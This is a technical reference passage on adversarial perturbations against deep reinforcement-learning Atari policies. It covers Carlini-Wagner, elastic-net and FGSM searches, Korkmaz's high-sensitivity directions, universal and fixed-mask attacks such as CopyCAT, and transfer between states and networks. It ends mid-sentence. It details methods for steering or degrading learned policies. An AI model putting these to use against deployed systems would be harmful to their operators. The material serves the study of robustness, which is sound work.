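# Shared adversarial directions and non-robust features in deep reinforcement learning policies

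## Background on policies, perturbations and non-robust features

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, with a numerical reward as the only signal of success. Networks trained this way can play many Atari video games at least as well as a person, using only the screen image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) recounts how two groups, Huang et al. and Kos and Song, showed at about the same time in 2017 that a small, calculated change to the image could sharply lower a network's score.

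Researchers later tested whether a change computed for one network at one moment of play also harms that network at other moments, networks from other training runs, and even networks that play other games. If it does, the weakness may come from something the networks share, such as the images they learned from, rather than from chance effects in a single training run. Much of the evidence comes from Atari studies that Ezgi Korkmaz published between 2021 and 2024.

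### How a network plays Atari

A policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action. Here the rule is a neural network and the observation is a processed piece of the screen. A raw Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the processing that became standard, in which each frame is converted to greyscale, shrunk, and cropped to the 84 by 84 pixels that cover the playing area, and the last four results are stacked. The policy therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. Four consecutive frames show which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network therefore doesn't need its own memory.

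Researchers usually call this stack the "state" and write it as $s$. They describe a game as a Markov decision process (MDP), a setting with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

The network learns a Q-value for each action: the total future reward to expect after taking that action now. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

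$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a,\ \pi\right].$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At their setting of 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than another has a little over a third of its weight. Their network has about 1.5 million parameters and one output per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output. A decision boundary lies wherever two actions tie for the highest output, and moving an observation across it changes the action the policy takes.

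Double deep Q-network, or DDQN, is the training algorithm behind most of the policies discussed below. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts each Q-value towards a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the estimates contain errors, the highest of them tends to be one that errs upwards, and the values inflate. DDQN reduces this by letting the current weights $\theta$ pick the next action while an older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$, scores it:

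$$Y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q\big(S_{t+1},\ \arg\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a;\theta);\ \theta^-\big).$$

On 49 games, the change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play scores zero. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that DDQN still trains only one value function, so the two estimates stay correlated and some overestimation persists. (Korkmaz's 2022 paper credits DDQN to a 2016 article by Wang and others, but van Hasselt, Guez and Silver developed it.) Sensitivity to perturbations depends less on the size of the Q-values than on their order. A small change to the image does damage when it raises a worse action's Q-value above the best action's, even if every estimate moves only slightly.

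### Two ways to find a perturbation

A perturbation is a vector of 28,224 small numbers, each added to one brightness value in the policy's input. Its direction determines which pixels brighten, which darken and in what proportion, while its length determines the overall size of the change.

The length of a perturbation depends on how we measure it. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one perturbation changes a single pixel by 0.5 and another changes a hundred pixels by 0.05 each. Both have an $L_2$ (Euclidean) length of 0.5. Their $L_1$ lengths, the sums of the absolute changes, are 0.5 and 5, so the second is longer. Their $L_\infty$ lengths, the largest absolute change to any pixel, are 0.5 and 0.05, so the first is longer.

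Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, devised the first of the two search methods for image classifiers. Korkmaz restates it for a policy in state $s$:

$$\min_{s'}\ c\cdot J(s') + \|s'-s\|_2^2.$$

Here $s'$ is the perturbed observation and $J$ is a loss that decreases as the policy moves away from its original action. The method looks for the nearest observation, in $L_2$ distance, at which the policy acts differently. The constant $c$ weights $J$ relative to the distance term. If $c$ is too small, the search barely moves from the original observation, and if it is too large, the search follows whatever changes the output fastest and ends up further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds.

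Korkmaz describes $J$ only as an augmented version of the training cost. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives a more explicit form, again for classifiers. It is the original class's output minus the highest output of any other class, and it reaches zero at the decision boundary. For a DDQN policy, the natural counterpart is the best action's Q-value minus the second-best action's.

The same paper introduced the elastic-net method, which adds a charge for $L_1$ length. In Korkmaz's notation it reads

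$$\min_{s'}\ c\cdot J(s') + \lambda_1\|s'-s\|_1 + \lambda_2\|s'-s\|_2^2.$$

This method also searches for a nearby observation that changes the action, but its penalty favors altering few pixels. With both weights set to 1, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for the single-pixel change above and 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 for the hundred-pixel change, although their $L_2$ lengths are equal. To keep the number of altered pixels small, after each step the algorithm resets any pixel that has changed by less than a threshold and moves the others part of the way back to their original values. Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero recovers the Carlini-Wagner objective.

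The difference matters for transfer. Chen and colleagues computed elastic-net perturbations of handwritten digits on an undefended network and tested them on a network defended by distillation. The perturbations succeeded nearly 99% of the time, and the paper reports that they transferred better than perturbations built on $L_2$ length alone.

Both methods need full access to the network's weights. Both also use gradient descent, which can miss the best solution, so a "minimal" perturbation is only the smallest one the search found.

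### Measuring harm without a correct answer

If a perturbation changes an image classifier's output from the correct label, "ostrich", to "vacuum", the change is itself an error. A game supplies no label for the right action in each state, and changing the action may do no harm. In the Atari game RoadRunner, for example, "left" and "left with fire" both move the player directly left, so a perturbation that swaps one for the other crosses a decision boundary but may not affect the outcome.

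Korkmaz therefore defines a high-sensitivity direction by lost reward. Write $R(\delta)$ for the total discounted reward of an episode in which the same vector $\delta$ shifts every observation. Then $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if some small step size $\epsilon$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\epsilon v)] \ll \mathbb{E}[R(0)] \quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}[R(\epsilon r)] \approx \mathbb{E}[R(0)],$$

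where $r$ is a random direction scaled to the same length as $v$. The second condition is the control. Any policy fails if the image changes enough, and a drop in reward under $v$ is informative only if an equally long random change leaves the reward about where it was.

The definition puts no number on "much less" or "about equal". In her experiments Korkmaz handles this by fixing one length, $\kappa$, at which random Gaussian noise has little effect, and rescaling every computed direction to it:

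$$s^* = s + \kappa\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

The Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net search returns a perturbation that may be just long enough to change one action in one state. The experiment keeps the perturbation's direction but rescales it to length $\kappa$. It then tests whether the rescaled perturbation does harm, possibly in states that were not used in the search.

To compare games with very different scoring, Korkmaz reports the impact of a perturbation:

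$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}.$$

$\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the clean score, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is the score under the perturbation, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is the score from taking the worst possible action in every state. In a hypothetical example, a policy earns 12,000 points in clean play, 2,000 when it always takes the worst action, and 4,500 under a perturbation. The perturbation's impact is (12,000 − 4,500) / (12,000 − 2,000) = 0.75. If random noise of the same length lowers the score to 11,600, its impact is only 0.04, so the perturbation points along a high-sensitivity direction.

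In the example, an impact of 0.75 corresponds to a 62.5% fall in score, because impact matches the percentage fall only when the worst-action score is zero. Impact can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, it is negative if a perturbed run beats the clean average by chance. Korkmaz averages over only ten episodes, so small differences may be noise.

The definition also uses discounted reward, while the impact is calculated from the final game score. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DDQN with every reward clipped to between −1 and 1, so a perturbation that makes a policy miss a few very large rewards can have a large impact even though the policy loses little clipped reward.

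### Features that predict well and break easily

One influential explanation for why such directions exist comes from image classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns. The paper supports this argument with experiments on relabelled images, and it begins from two definitions.

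A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has applied the worst perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

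$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \geq 0$.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both useful and non-robust. Suppose that in a paddle game the right move $y$ is up (+1) or down (−1) equally often, and that a hundred background pixels are brighter than average by 0.01 when the right move is up and darker by 0.01 when it is down. Let $f$ be the average deviation of those pixels divided by 0.01. Then $f$ always equals $y$, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can shift all hundred against the label, which moves $f$ by 2 and takes $y \cdot f$ from 1 to −1. The feature then predicts the wrong move every time, although no player would notice the change.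 For a second feature with a contrast of 0.5, the same adversary could only reduce $y \cdot f$ from 1 to 0.96.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the permitted set of perturbations. With a limit of 0.005 per pixel, the faint pattern would keep half its usefulness and count as robust. A claim that a policy relies on non-robust features is therefore incomplete without a perturbation size.

Both formulas are also hard to apply to policies because they need a label $y$, which a game does not provide. The trained policy's action could serve as the label, but then "useful" would mean "agrees with the policy" rather than "helps to win". Korkmaz uses "non-robust features" informally for policies, to mean patterns that help the policy decide and that small perturbations can alter.

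Adversarial training, the standard countermeasure, minimises the loss at the worst permitted perturbation of each input, so learning a pattern that the adversary can reverse no longer helps reduce the loss. Korkmaz tests a version called SA-DDQN on Atari. Zhang and others introduced it in 2020, adding a penalty to DDQN that is meant to keep bounded perturbations from changing the chosen action.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

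Studies of shared sensitivity can support three different statements about a pair of policies, A and B.

A perturbation **transfers** from A to B if a vector computed for A also lowers B's score and a random vector of the same length does not. This is a claim about behaviour, and the impact measure tests it directly.

**Two directions are aligned** when the vector that the search finds for A and the one it finds for B point nearly the same way. Alignment is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. In 28,224 dimensions even a small cosine can be informative, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.006 in magnitude (1/√28,224, calculated for this reference).

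The claim that **two policies use the same feature** means that both networks have learned to respond to the same pattern in the image, and that this pattern helps each of them play.

A perturbation can transfer between two policies even when their weakest directions are not aligned. Suppose B switches to one wrong action after a step of 0.1 along pattern $q$, and to another after a step of 0.3 along an orthogonal pattern $p$, which is also A's weakest direction. The search on B returns $q$ and the search on A returns $p$, but a step of 0.3 along $p$ still defeats both policies. Alignment also doesn't guarantee transfer, because B's margin along a shared weakest direction may be so wide that the step that defeats A leaves B's actions unchanged.

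Concluding that policies share a feature is the largest inferential step. Ilyas and colleagues argue that transfer can arise from shared features, since networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns. They also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other sources, citing Nakkiran (2019), who built some that exploit no useful feature. Those examples were designed not to transfer, which fits the theory, but they show that fooling a network is not by itself evidence of a feature. Besides their images, many Atari policies share a network architecture, down to the size and stride of the first layer's filters. Two such networks might overreact to the same pattern because of that architecture, whether or not the pattern predicts anything in either game.

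The papers do not always distinguish these claims. Korkmaz writes that high-sensitivity directions are "correlated across MDPs", but the evidence is a set of impact scores, which measure transfer rather than the angles between directions. The further conclusion that the games themselves contain shared non-robust features needs a separate argument.

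## Why one direction can mislead a policy in many states

A direction computed in one state of a game can mislead a policy in many others, even though the states differ. Korkmaz offers an explanation based on a policy much simpler than a neural network, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A given perturbation changes an action's score in this policy by the same amount in every state.

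### A linear policy and Proposition 3.2

Give each action $a$ a weight vector $w_a$, with one weight for each input. The action's score in state $s$ is the inner product $\langle w_a, s\rangle$: multiply every input by its weight and add the results. The policy takes the action with the highest score. After a step $\epsilon v$, the lead of action $a$ over action $b$ is

$$\langle w_a - w_b,\ s+\epsilon v\rangle = \langle w_a - w_b,\ s\rangle + \epsilon\,\langle w_a - w_b,\ v\rangle.$$

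The last term does not contain $s$, so if $v$ cuts $a$'s lead over $b$ by 0.2 in one state, it does so in every state. $b$ then overtakes $a$ wherever the lead was smaller than 0.2.

This doesn't yet make $v$ a high-sensitivity direction, because the new action may be harmless and a random step might do just as much. Proposition 3.2 in Korkmaz deals with both points under four assumptions:

- No two weight vectors are too similar: $\langle w_a, w_{a'}\rangle < \alpha\cdot\min\{\|w_a\|^2, \|w_{a'}\|^2\}$ for some constant $\alpha < 1$.
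- Their lengths are comparable: $\|w_a\| \le \beta\|w_{a'}\|$ for some constant $\beta > 1$ and every pair of actions.
- A set of states $S_1$ supplies a significant fraction of the total reward. In each of these states the best action $a^*(s)$ earns 1, and one particular action $b$ earns 0 in a significant fraction of them.
- In every state in $S_1$, the best action leads each other action by more than $c$ and less than $d$, where $c$ and $d$ are positive constants.

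Then $w_b$, the weight vector of the bad action, is a high-sensitivity direction.

The proof first shows that a step along $w_b$ harms the policy. Let $\epsilon = 2d/\big((1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2\big)$. The step $\epsilon w_b$ raises the score of $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$ and the score of any other action by less than $\epsilon\alpha\|w_b\|^2$, so $b$ gains more than $(1-\alpha)\epsilon\|w_b\|^2 = 2d$ relative to every other action. Since $b$ was less than $d$ behind the top-scoring action in every state in $S_1$, it is now more than $d$ ahead of every other action in those states.

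The other half concerns a random vector $r$ of the same length as $w_b$. In $n$ dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. Precisely, $|\langle r, w_a\rangle|$ stays below $t\|w_a\|\|w_b\|/\sqrt{n}$ except with a probability that falls exponentially in $t^2$. After the step $\epsilon r$, the best action still leads by at least

$$c - \frac{4td\beta^3}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n}}.$$

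Choosing $t = c(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n}/(8d\beta^3)$ makes the subtracted term equal to $c/2$. The lead then stays positive and the policy acts as before, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

The appendix concludes that the policy earns nothing anywhere in $S_1$, which is too strong, because the third assumption makes $b$ worthless only in a significant fraction of those states. The proposition still holds, but with a smaller loss. The argument also treats $S_1$ as fixed, although a policy that keeps taking $b$ will soon reach states it would not otherwise have visited. It also matters that $c$ does not shrink as the number of inputs grows, because random noise would change actions too if leads shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

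### The sizes involved

This example uses invented weights, and its figures were calculated for this reference. Every weight vector has length 1, every pair has an inner product of 0.2, and the best action leads each of the others by between 0.05 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $d = 0.10$, the proof's formula gives a step of 0.25. This step along $w_b$ adds 0.25 to the score of $b$ and 0.05 to every other score, so $b$ gains 0.20 on every other action and ends 0.10 ahead of the best action even if it started 0.10 behind.

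A random step of the same length would usually not change which action scores highest. The difference between two weight vectors has length $\sqrt{1+1-0.4} \approx 1.26$, and with 28,224 inputs a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/168 with that difference. The step therefore shifts one score against another by roughly 0.25 × 1.26 / 168, or 0.002, while the narrowest lead is about 27 times larger.

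The harmful step can also be invisible. If all entries of $w_b$ have the same magnitude, the step changes each brightness value by only 0.0015 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than half of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Many changes that are each too small for the image format to record can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of image classifiers on this effect.

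The Atari experiments use the direction that a search finds in one state, which is generally not $w_b$. In the linear example, the shortest perturbation that changes the action points along $w_k - w_{a^*}$, where $k$ is the runner-up in that state. A step of 0.25 in this direction raises $k$ by 0.32 relative to $a^*$ and by 0.16 relative to any third action. Both gains exceed the widest lead, so a direction found in one state makes the policy choose $k$ in every state. This may not do harm, because $k$ was the runner-up in the original state and is not necessarily a bad action.

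### How much alignment transfer needs

The proposition concerns one policy. Suppose a second linear policy has weight vectors $u_a$, and we give it a step of length $\kappa$ along a unit vector $v$ computed for the first. Action $b$ then gains on action $a$ by

$$\kappa\,\langle v,\ u_b - u_a\rangle = \kappa\,\|u_b - u_a\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the borrowed direction and $u_b - u_a$, the target's own direction for switching from $a$ to $b$. Nothing in the proposition makes this cosine larger than chance. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, it is typically about 1/168, and the borrowed direction does no more than noise.

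A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but it still produces 17 times the typical random shift. Whether that shift changes an action depends on the length of the step. The table, also calculated for this reference, gives the gain of one action on another when the second policy has the same vector lengths, inner products and leads as the first.

| Step length | Random direction | Borrowed direction, cosine 0.1 | Target's own direction |
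|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1.33 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 1.68 |

A step of length 0.25 along the borrowed direction fails because it reduces the lead by only 0.03, and every lead is at least 0.05. A step of length 0.80 closes even the widest lead, while a random step of the same length is still harmless.

Korkmaz chooses $\kappa$ so that random noise of that size leaves performance intact, which permits steps much longer than the target's own weakest direction requires. In the last row of the table, noise shifts the scores by a tenth of the widest lead. To close that lead, a borrowed direction needs a cosine of only about 0.06 with the target's own direction, ten times the chance value. This is an angle of more than 86 degrees, so a direction can transfer strongly even if it is only weakly aligned with the target's. A low impact score does not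 rule out alignment either, since the step may have been too short.

### One perturbation for many images

Much of the theory of shared directions comes from image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector that would change a network's label on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current vector fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that pushes that image over a decision boundary, then trims the total to a fixed size. The resulting vectors changed no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels, but they altered the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network.

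"Universal adversarial perturbations" attributes the success of a single perturbation across many images to the geometry of the classifier's decision boundaries. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's classification is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so collecting these perturbations for many images shows which way the boundaries face. In one network, CaffeNet, most of them lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace found this way fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random vector of the same length.

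*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem based on this observation. The theorem assumes that the boundaries are flat near the data, that each image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and that the perpendiculars to the boundaries lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. Then there is a single vector of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, $m$ is $L-1$, because every perpendicular is a difference between two weight vectors. A linear policy with the 18 actions of RoadRunner therefore has $m = 17$. By this reference's calculation, adding or subtracting a vector at most 14 times as long as the distance to the nearest boundary would change the action in at least half the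 states, whereas random noise would need a length on the order of 168 times that distance.

The subspace also complicates the comparison between two policies. The chance cosine of 1/168 holds for directions spread evenly over all 28,224 dimensions, but learned directions may occupy far fewer. Two otherwise unrelated directions in the same 100-dimensional subspace would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 (1/√100), which is enough for transfer in the table above. Two policies might share such a subspace merely because they have the same architecture or because Atari screens look broadly similar. Gaussian noise does not control for this because it spreads over every dimension.

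### From one network to another

To explain transfer between networks more specifically, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that this data would produce, and so learn similar weights. They tested this by perturbing handwritten digits to fool a deep network, then showing the digits to two shallow networks. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the deep network and a network of radial basis functions, which responds only near learned points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. The argument applies better to policies from two training runs of one game than to policies for two different games, which share neither images nor correct actions.

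A target policy can also be vulnerable to many borrowed directions at once. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that in $d$ dimensions at most $\min\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor, d\}$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient, and that this maximum is attainable. The limit holds because, by the Pythagorean theorem, the squared cosines cannot add up to more than 1. For a cosine of 0.1, the maximum is 100 directions if $d$ is at least 100. Two perturbations can therefore both succeed against a policy even if they are perpendicular to each other. Similarly, different universal perturbations for the same classifier had normalized inner products of at most 0.1.

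Tramèr's group found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled a fully connected network trained on digits. About 25 of them also fooled a second fully connected network. For two convolutional networks, the type that Atari policies use, the averages were 15 and 2. The group also found that, in the adversarial direction, a typical decision boundary lay 1.64 from the image and the boundaries of two networks lay 0.32 apart, so a step slightly longer than the minimum needed to cross one boundary would usually cross both.

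Transfer can come from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, a direction that can be computed without a network. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. They proved that such transfer occurs if the model's final weights point partly along the difference between the class averages in its internal features and its earlier layers roughly preserve that direction. This has no direct counterpart for two games, because their states do not fall into a common set of classes.

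The same group built a case where adversarial perturbations do not transfer. They altered two centre pixels in every image so that the product of their values was negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations could still fool each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. So two models can be accurate on the same task and both be vulnerable to small perturbations without being vulnerable to the same ones.

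Other experiments varied gradient alignment directly. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared eight pairs of digit networks trained to have parallel input gradients with eight pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same tendency on colour photographs. Both results agree with the cosine formula, although the 17% transfer rate between perpendicular pairs suggests that gradients at the starting image do not fully explain transfer.

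*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of five large photograph classifiers were almost perpendicular to one another, yet images perturbed to fool one network left the others with an accuracy of only 5% to 39%. Step length may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier results. These perturbations changed pixels by about 23 brightness levels (root mean square), and over that distance even a small cosine between gradients can be enough to fool a second network. When a perturbation was designed to produce a particular wrong label, a second network gave that label at most 4% of the time. For a policy, this would mean that a borrowed direction may change the action without producing the intended one.

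### Where a deep policy stops being linear

In Proposition 3.2, sharing across states was automatic because the weights were the same in every state. In a deep policy, the gradient of the difference between two Q-values replaces $w_a - w_b$, and it changes from state to state. Two states of one deep policy are therefore like two separate linear policies. A direction transfers between the states only if its cosine with the relevant gradient is large enough in each, and researchers have to measure whether it is.

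Korkmaz calls it "plausible" that the result carries over to deep policies, reasoning that random steps will be nearly perpendicular to a few special directions. That is a good reason to expect random steps to be harmless, but it doesn't explain why the special directions should be the same in every state.

Even in a single state, the gradient can be inaccurate over a whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined classifiers that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and found that paths in the direction of the gradient's sign crossed more of these regions than random paths did. This contradicts the assumption in Goodfellow's explanation that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. His practical conclusion that the direction matters more than the starting point could still hold for another reason.

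Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the curvature of decision boundaries. The perpendiculars to a deep classifier's boundaries span more dimensions than the number of classes, so the theorem for flat boundaries accounts only for universal vectors much longer than the ones they observed. But along certain directions, the boundaries near many different images bend towards the image, so a short step crosses them. Using just 100 images, they identified a subspace of such directions in a small colour-image network. Random vectors from it fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images at a fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs. Two networks with different architectures shared some of these directions. A deep policy could likewise have directions that work in many states even if its gradients differ from state to state, though this evidence comes only from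 classifiers.

The Atari results are also weak evidence of a departure from the linear model. In the linear example, a sufficiently long step changes every affected action to the same replacement. In five games, Korkmaz found that the action or pair of actions she singled out received between 19% and 71% of the changes. A linear policy would also switch to several different actions if the step were too short for one action to overtake the others in every state, so these percentages don't show whether curvature or a short step caused the spread.

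## Transfer between states, training runs and algorithms within one game

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether one direction works in many states of a game, or on a second network trained to play it. Most of the early experiments use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow's group devised for image classifiers. It changes every input value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient:

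$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

For a policy, the loss $J$ is low when the network puts nearly all its weight on the action it ranks highest, so raising $J$ shifts weight away from that action. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per state, while a Carlini-Wagner search needs many. FGSM doesn't look for the shortest perturbation, and on an input of 28,224 values it usually returns a vector of Euclidean length $168\epsilon$, whatever the state.

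### Reusing a perturbation on later frames

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, ran the simplest test of transfer between states. They trained a policy to play Pong with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing the highest Q-value. The network saw single greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.001, Kos and Song compared three schedules:

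- a new perturbation in every frame;
- a new perturbation in every tenth frame, with the nine frames in between left clean;
- a new perturbation in every tenth frame, which they then reused on the nine frames that followed.

The second schedule did little harm, but the third did as much as the first. The second and third differ only in the nine reused copies, so those copies must account for most of the third schedule's damage, even though Kos and Song did not compute them for the frames to which they applied them.

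The reuse spans only ten frames, which is less than 1% of an episode, since the second schedule needed about 125 perturbations per episode, or one for every ten of roughly 1,250 frames. Ten consecutive frames of Pong differ mainly in the positions of the ball and the paddles. The result therefore shows that a direction still works after small changes of state, but not whether it would still work a minute later.

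As a control, Kos and Song used random noise drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and an upper limit. Limits up to 0.02 barely affected the score, while limits of 0.05 and above severely reduced it. By this reference's calculation, noise with a limit of 0.02 has a typical Euclidean length more than 11 times that of the FGSM perturbation, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size.

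In the same paper, Kos and Song also tested perturbing only frames where the policy's own value estimate was high, which in Pong means that a point is near. This took about 120 perturbations per episode, almost as many as the second schedule, but did far more damage. The final score may therefore not distinguish a borrowed perturbation that works only in the moments before a point from one that works in every frame.

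They also mapped the policy's actions on a plane through a single Pong frame, with the FGSM direction along one axis and a random perpendicular direction along the other. The A3C policy's actions formed a patchwork, whereas a linear policy would divide the plane into a few regions with straight borders. The patchwork remained after Kos and Song merged the six available actions into the three movements they cause. Some of it may be sampling noise, since the policy samples its actions and each point shows the most common of only seven draws. Still, the map suggests that a linear approximation of a deep policy may be unreliable over more than a short distance.

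### One mask for a whole episode

Later attacks extended the reuse from ten frames to entire episodes. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced an attack that averages the gradients from the first states of an episode, computes a single FGSM-style mask from the average, and adds it to every remaining state. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues recorded one episode, computed a mask from its states, and added the same mask to every state of later episodes.

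The mask was built in three ways. The first adapts the universal-perturbation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli's group. It uses only the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most, as measured by the spread of the Q-values, and aims to change the action in 95% of them. The second does the same but must use the same 84 by 84 pattern in all four frames of the input. The third takes the sign of the average gradient, as the 2019 attack does, but computes it from recorded states, so the same mask can be used in every later episode.

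The group tested the masks on Breakout, Freeway and Pong, using policies trained with DQN (the predecessor of DDQN), A2C and PPO. A2C and PPO, like A3C, adjust action probabilities directly. The table gives the DQN policies' average scores over ten episodes when no input value changes by more than 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit image.

| Perturbation | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
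| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| New FGSM perturbation in every state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed mask from the minimal-change search | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| Fixed mask, one pattern repeated in all four frames | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| Fixed mask from the average gradient | −21.0 | 0.5 |

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so two of the fixed masks turned a policy that won every point into one that lost every point. If the worst possible Freeway score is zero, the impacts in that game are 0.94, 0.88 and 0.99 (calculated for this reference). Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop. The minimal-change mask cut the score by more than half for every combination of game and algorithm once $\epsilon$ reached 0.004, about one grey level. At 0.01, only the PPO policy for Freeway kept a meaningful part of its score.

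A mask that repeats the same pattern in all four frames cancels out in any calculation that detects movement by subtracting one frame from another. This mask still reduced the Pong score to −19.8, so the damage doesn't depend on a false impression of movement.

Tekgul and colleagues suspected that the average-gradient mask works partly because Atari states are so similar. Successive frames are nearly identical, and one episode of a game closely resembles the next. They tested this by building the same kind of mask for VGG-16, which classifies photographs that are unrelated to one another. The mask changed at most 30% of the labels, compared with the 78% that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had reported for a universal perturbation of the same size. A single direction may work throughout a game of Pong largely because most of the screen never changes.

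The masks above only push a policy away from its preferred action. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) aimed for more in *CopyCAT*, which uses a separate fixed mask for each action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, gives the objective. For a chosen action $a^*$, the attacker looks for the mask $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x+\delta)\big],$$

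the average probability of that action over a set $D$ of observations collected beforehand. During play, the attacker adds whichever mask matches the action it wants next, and so steers the policy without any further calculation. The survey rates fixed masks as cheaper but less effective than perturbations made for each observation.

A CopyCAT mask is the deep-network counterpart of the vector $w_b$ in Proposition 3.2, which raises the score of action $b$ in every state. The CopyCAT mask has to favour the same action everywhere, whereas the masks in the table only have to disrupt play, so they may cause "up" in one state and "stay" in another.

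### What a fixed mask implies about the gradients

A fixed mask that works in most states puts a limit on how different the gradients in those states can be. The argument here is this reference's own, and it treats the policy as linear over the length of the mask. In each state $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the difference between a replacement action's Q-value and the preferred action's, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the mask, pointing along the unit vector $r$, has a cosine of at least $c$ with every $g_i$. The average gradient $\bar g$ then also satisfies $\langle \bar g, r\rangle \ge c$, so its length is at least $c$. The squared length of $\bar g$ equals the average of $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ over all pairs of states, counting each state's pair with itself, and therefore

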